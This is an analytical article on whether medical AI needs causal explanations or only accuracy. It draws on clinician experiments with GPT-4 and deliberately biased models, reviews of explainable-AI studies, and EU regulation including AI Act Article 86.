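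Another program learned to predict survival from slides of colorectal cancer. Experts who studied its results noticed that small groups of tumour cells near fat were typical of high-risk patients. Plass and colleagues say independent studies must now show that this feature correlates with survival in other patients. Such studies would support using the feature for prediction, but they would not show that it shortens patients' lives. Even advocates of causability can therefore accept correlation as the standard for a predictive tool.

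### The case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine is often opaque, because doctors can learn that a treatment works long before they learn why. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) discusses this view and its standard examples. Citrus fruit protected sailors from scurvy before anyone could explain how, and doctors relied on aspirin without knowing exactly how it worked. If accuracy is often enough for a doctor's decision, it may be unreasonable to demand more than accuracy from software.

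Carissa Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin always works in the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A doctor's long experience with an earlier version of an algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to the current one.

Pierce and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that accuracy is enough to justify following a program's advice for current patients, provided the program is more accurate than any other available tool. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit has no time to work out the mechanism behind every recommendation. Causal explanation matters for future patients because it helps researchers improve treatments and predictions.

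Their main example is acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function that often accompanies sepsis. Patients who have both are at high risk of death, so a program could use kidney injury to predict death accurately. But a drug that completely prevented kidney injury might save few lives if sepsis mostly kills in other ways. To estimate the drug's benefit, researchers need to know how much of the risk of death is caused by the kidney injury.

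Pierce and colleagues also describe a causal explanation that misled doctors. Dopamine increases urine production, so doctors used to give it to protect the kidneys. Randomised trials then linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths, and doctors abandoned the practice. Pierce and colleagues conclude that an explanation cannot justify a treatment unless trials confirm that the treatment works.

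The dopamine case is a good argument against trusting untested mechanisms, but it doesn't show that doctors don't need causal knowledge. A randomised trial provides evidence about the effects of an intervention. By James Woodward's standard, the trials improved doctors' causal understanding, because doctors could now correctly predict what would happen if they gave the drug.

Doctors also need to know what a program is predicting. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among programs that predict it. Most of the programs reportedly used the same international definition, but their versions usually left out urine output, its most informative criterion. Even if a warning is accurate, a doctor can't use it to choose a treatment without knowing which condition it refers to.

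### When hospitals change their habits

A program's accuracy depends on the practices of the hospital that tested it. Pierce and colleagues concede this, and mention a program that bases its diagnosis partly on the type of X-ray machine. Suppose a hospital uses portable machines only for patients who are too ill to walk, and a program has learned to report pneumonia for every image from a portable machine. If a second hospital has the same mix of patients but uses portable machines for everyone, the program will report pneumonia in every patient X-rayed there.

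| Invented figures | First hospital, portable | First hospital, fixed | Second hospital, portable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Program's diagnosis | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Correct diagnoses | 60 | 360 | 100 |

The program is right about 420 of 500 patients (84%) in the first hospital but only 100 of 500 (20%) in the second.

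Supporters of the accuracy view can reply that the second hospital should have tested the program on its own patients. London recommends that regulators limit each system to the tasks for which its accuracy and reliability have been tested. A local test would have exposed the problem without any explanation of the program. But one test would not protect the first hospital if it later bought more portable machines. Only repeated testing would reveal the change, and by then some patients would have received wrong diagnoses.

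Using a program can also change the care that its predictions depend on, as it would if doctors stopped sending asthmatic patients to intensive care. The program's accuracy under the usual care doesn't show which patients can safely go without that care. To find out, researchers would have to compare how patients do with and without it.

Clinicians need more causal knowledge for some decisions than for others. To recognise a disease that a patient already has, they may need only a system that is accurate on recent, local cases. To choose a treatment, they need to know what it does, but they can learn that from a trial instead of from the system's explanation.

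Explanations might still help doctors spot problems before accuracy falls. A doctor who saw that the program relied on the type of machine could expect more errors when the hospital replaced its equipment. This only helps if doctors notice such faults and act on them.

### Do explanations expose a faulty model?

In the largest experiment on this question, explanations did not clearly protect clinicians from AI errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

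The participants judged two cases without AI and then six with predictions from an AI model. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see image-based explanations as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

The researchers meant the biased model's explanations to look obviously wrong. The explanations highlighted information irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the model.

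| Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0%, percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little or not at all, but they are very unlikely to have prevented most of the harm.

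Jabbour and colleagues measured the accuracy of diagnoses, not causal understanding. Some participants may not have realised that the model was responding to bone density, while others may have known this and trusted the model anyway. Clearer explanations would address the first problem, and better training in when to reject advice would address the second. It would have helped to distinguish the two if participants had been asked whether the prediction would change if the patient's bones were denser.

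A newer experiment had more encouraging results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The other three received advice from GPT-4, one as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

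Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who worked alone (by 12.2 percentage points), those who saw only a diagnosis (7.2 points) and those who saw a list (9.7 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists detect GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support this.

| Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step by step |
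|---|---|---|---|
| When it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| When it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |

The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's accompanying explanation was correct. For radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses, the table counts only the first. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw a list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better than the diagnosis-only group mainly because they accepted correct advice more often.

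GPT-4 itself was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of 20 diagnoses right instead of 15. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. In a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over a diagnosis alone. When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, that advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.081). The reasoning probably helped, but the experiment does not establish how.

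Spitzer and colleagues also measured decisions rather than causal understanding. Radiologists in all three advice groups found the advice about equally helpful, but nobody asked them which findings had led GPT-4 to its diagnosis. They might have used the text as a checklist for examining the scan, which could improve their diagnoses even if the text didn't describe what caused GPT-4's answer.

Other studies also disagree. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. In another study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps, so most of the gain came from the predictions. In a third, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heatmaps during real work and did not change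 their diagnoses.

### What clinicians understood

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, including the studies of neurosurgeons and emergency physicians. The largest study had 118 participants, and 33 had ten or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues considered about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

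| Explicitly measured outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results for understandability look good, but they combine tests of comprehension with ratings of how clear an explanation seemed. One study tested how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of AI output. They often rated their own understanding higher than their test results supported, as lay users did in several simulation tests. Such a test measures causal understanding only if participants have to say what would change the output or the patient's condition.

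The safety studies examined whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. In one, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer cases, and more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made their diagnoses less accurate.

Clinicians do not always prefer causal explanations. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five realistic patients whom a neural network predicted were likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Participants saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule for each patient. They said all three improved their understanding of the model, and attributions had the strongest effects.

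Brown and colleagues also asked participants to rank the five measurements that best indicated the patient's high risk, and let them revise the ranking after each explanation. The explanations changed the rankings, which is direct evidence that explanations of a model affect what clinicians think about a patient. The revised rankings weren't necessarily more accurate, though.

One of the study's examples shows that changes that lower the predicted risk may not help the patient. The counterfactual explanation indicated that the predicted risk would fall below the high-risk threshold if the patient had a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less supplied oxygen. Staff give patients more oxygen because they are struggling to breathe, so reducing it could be dangerous. The participants surely knew this from their training, not from the explanation. Brown and colleagues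 measured self-reported understanding but did not test whether participants could tell which changes would help the patient.

Clinicians may also like an explanation because it agrees with them. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), many heart specialists said that SHAP attributions matched their clinical experience. One was pleased that the most important input was NT-proBNP, a substance that the heart releases under strain. NT-proBNP is a useful sign of heart failure, but it doesn't cause the strain. The specialist's agreement supports the model as a predictor, but it doesn't show that anyone learned what to treat.

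*The Explainability Paradox* (Evans and Retzlaff, 2022) used quantitative and qualitative methods to study how users interact with several kinds of explanation in digital pathology. Plass and colleagues cite the study when they warn that ambiguous explanations can encourage confirmation bias and lead to false interpretations. For example, a pathologist who already suspects a tumour might take a highlighted area as proof that the program detected one, although the highlight shows only that the area affected the output. How people use explanations is closer to causability than diagnostic accuracy is, but the study did not test whether users could predict what would change a result.

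Researchers can also test whether clinicians use explanations by giving them false ones. For ten cases in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers randomly mismatched the inputs and their contributions, and experts checked that the resulting explanations were implausible. Clinicians then chose insulin doses without knowing that the explanations were false. The researchers scored the accuracy of the doses together with the clinicians' confidence, so this study also measured decisions.

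*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026) reviews two studies in which health professionals were interested in the model's output but not in how the model works. One resident physician said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works." These findings are consistent with the accuracy view, although people who don't ask for an explanation may still need one when the model is wrong.

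### What European law asks for

The European Union's in vitro diagnostic regulation of 2017 covers software that analyses tissue slides for diagnosis. Manufacturers must provide evidence of scientific validity (a proven link between the output and a medical condition), analytical performance (accurate and reliable output) and clinical performance. Plass and colleagues argue that nobody can demonstrate scientific validity for a black box, and that manufacturers therefore need explainability and causability.

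That goes further than the requirement as Plass and colleagues describe it. A link between an output and a condition is an association, which a manufacturer can demonstrate by comparing the program's results with confirmed diagnoses. Explanations can help reveal why a program fails, and they reasonably want clinical studies to evaluate the interface as well as the algorithm. But the regulation does not require manufacturers to measure users' causal understanding.

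*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) says that the EU's AI Act will require every AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users. Article 86 of the Act creates a narrower right to an explanation, which belongs to people affected by certain decisions, such as patients, and not to the clinicians who use the system. The decision must rely on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

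Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so Article 86 could apply to a program that helps decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Most diagnostic software is high-risk under a different part of the Act, which covers regulated products, and Article 86 doesn't apply to it. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the article applies from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems.

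Where Article 86 applies, the organisation using the system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to explain what would have changed the patient's health or check whether the patient understood.
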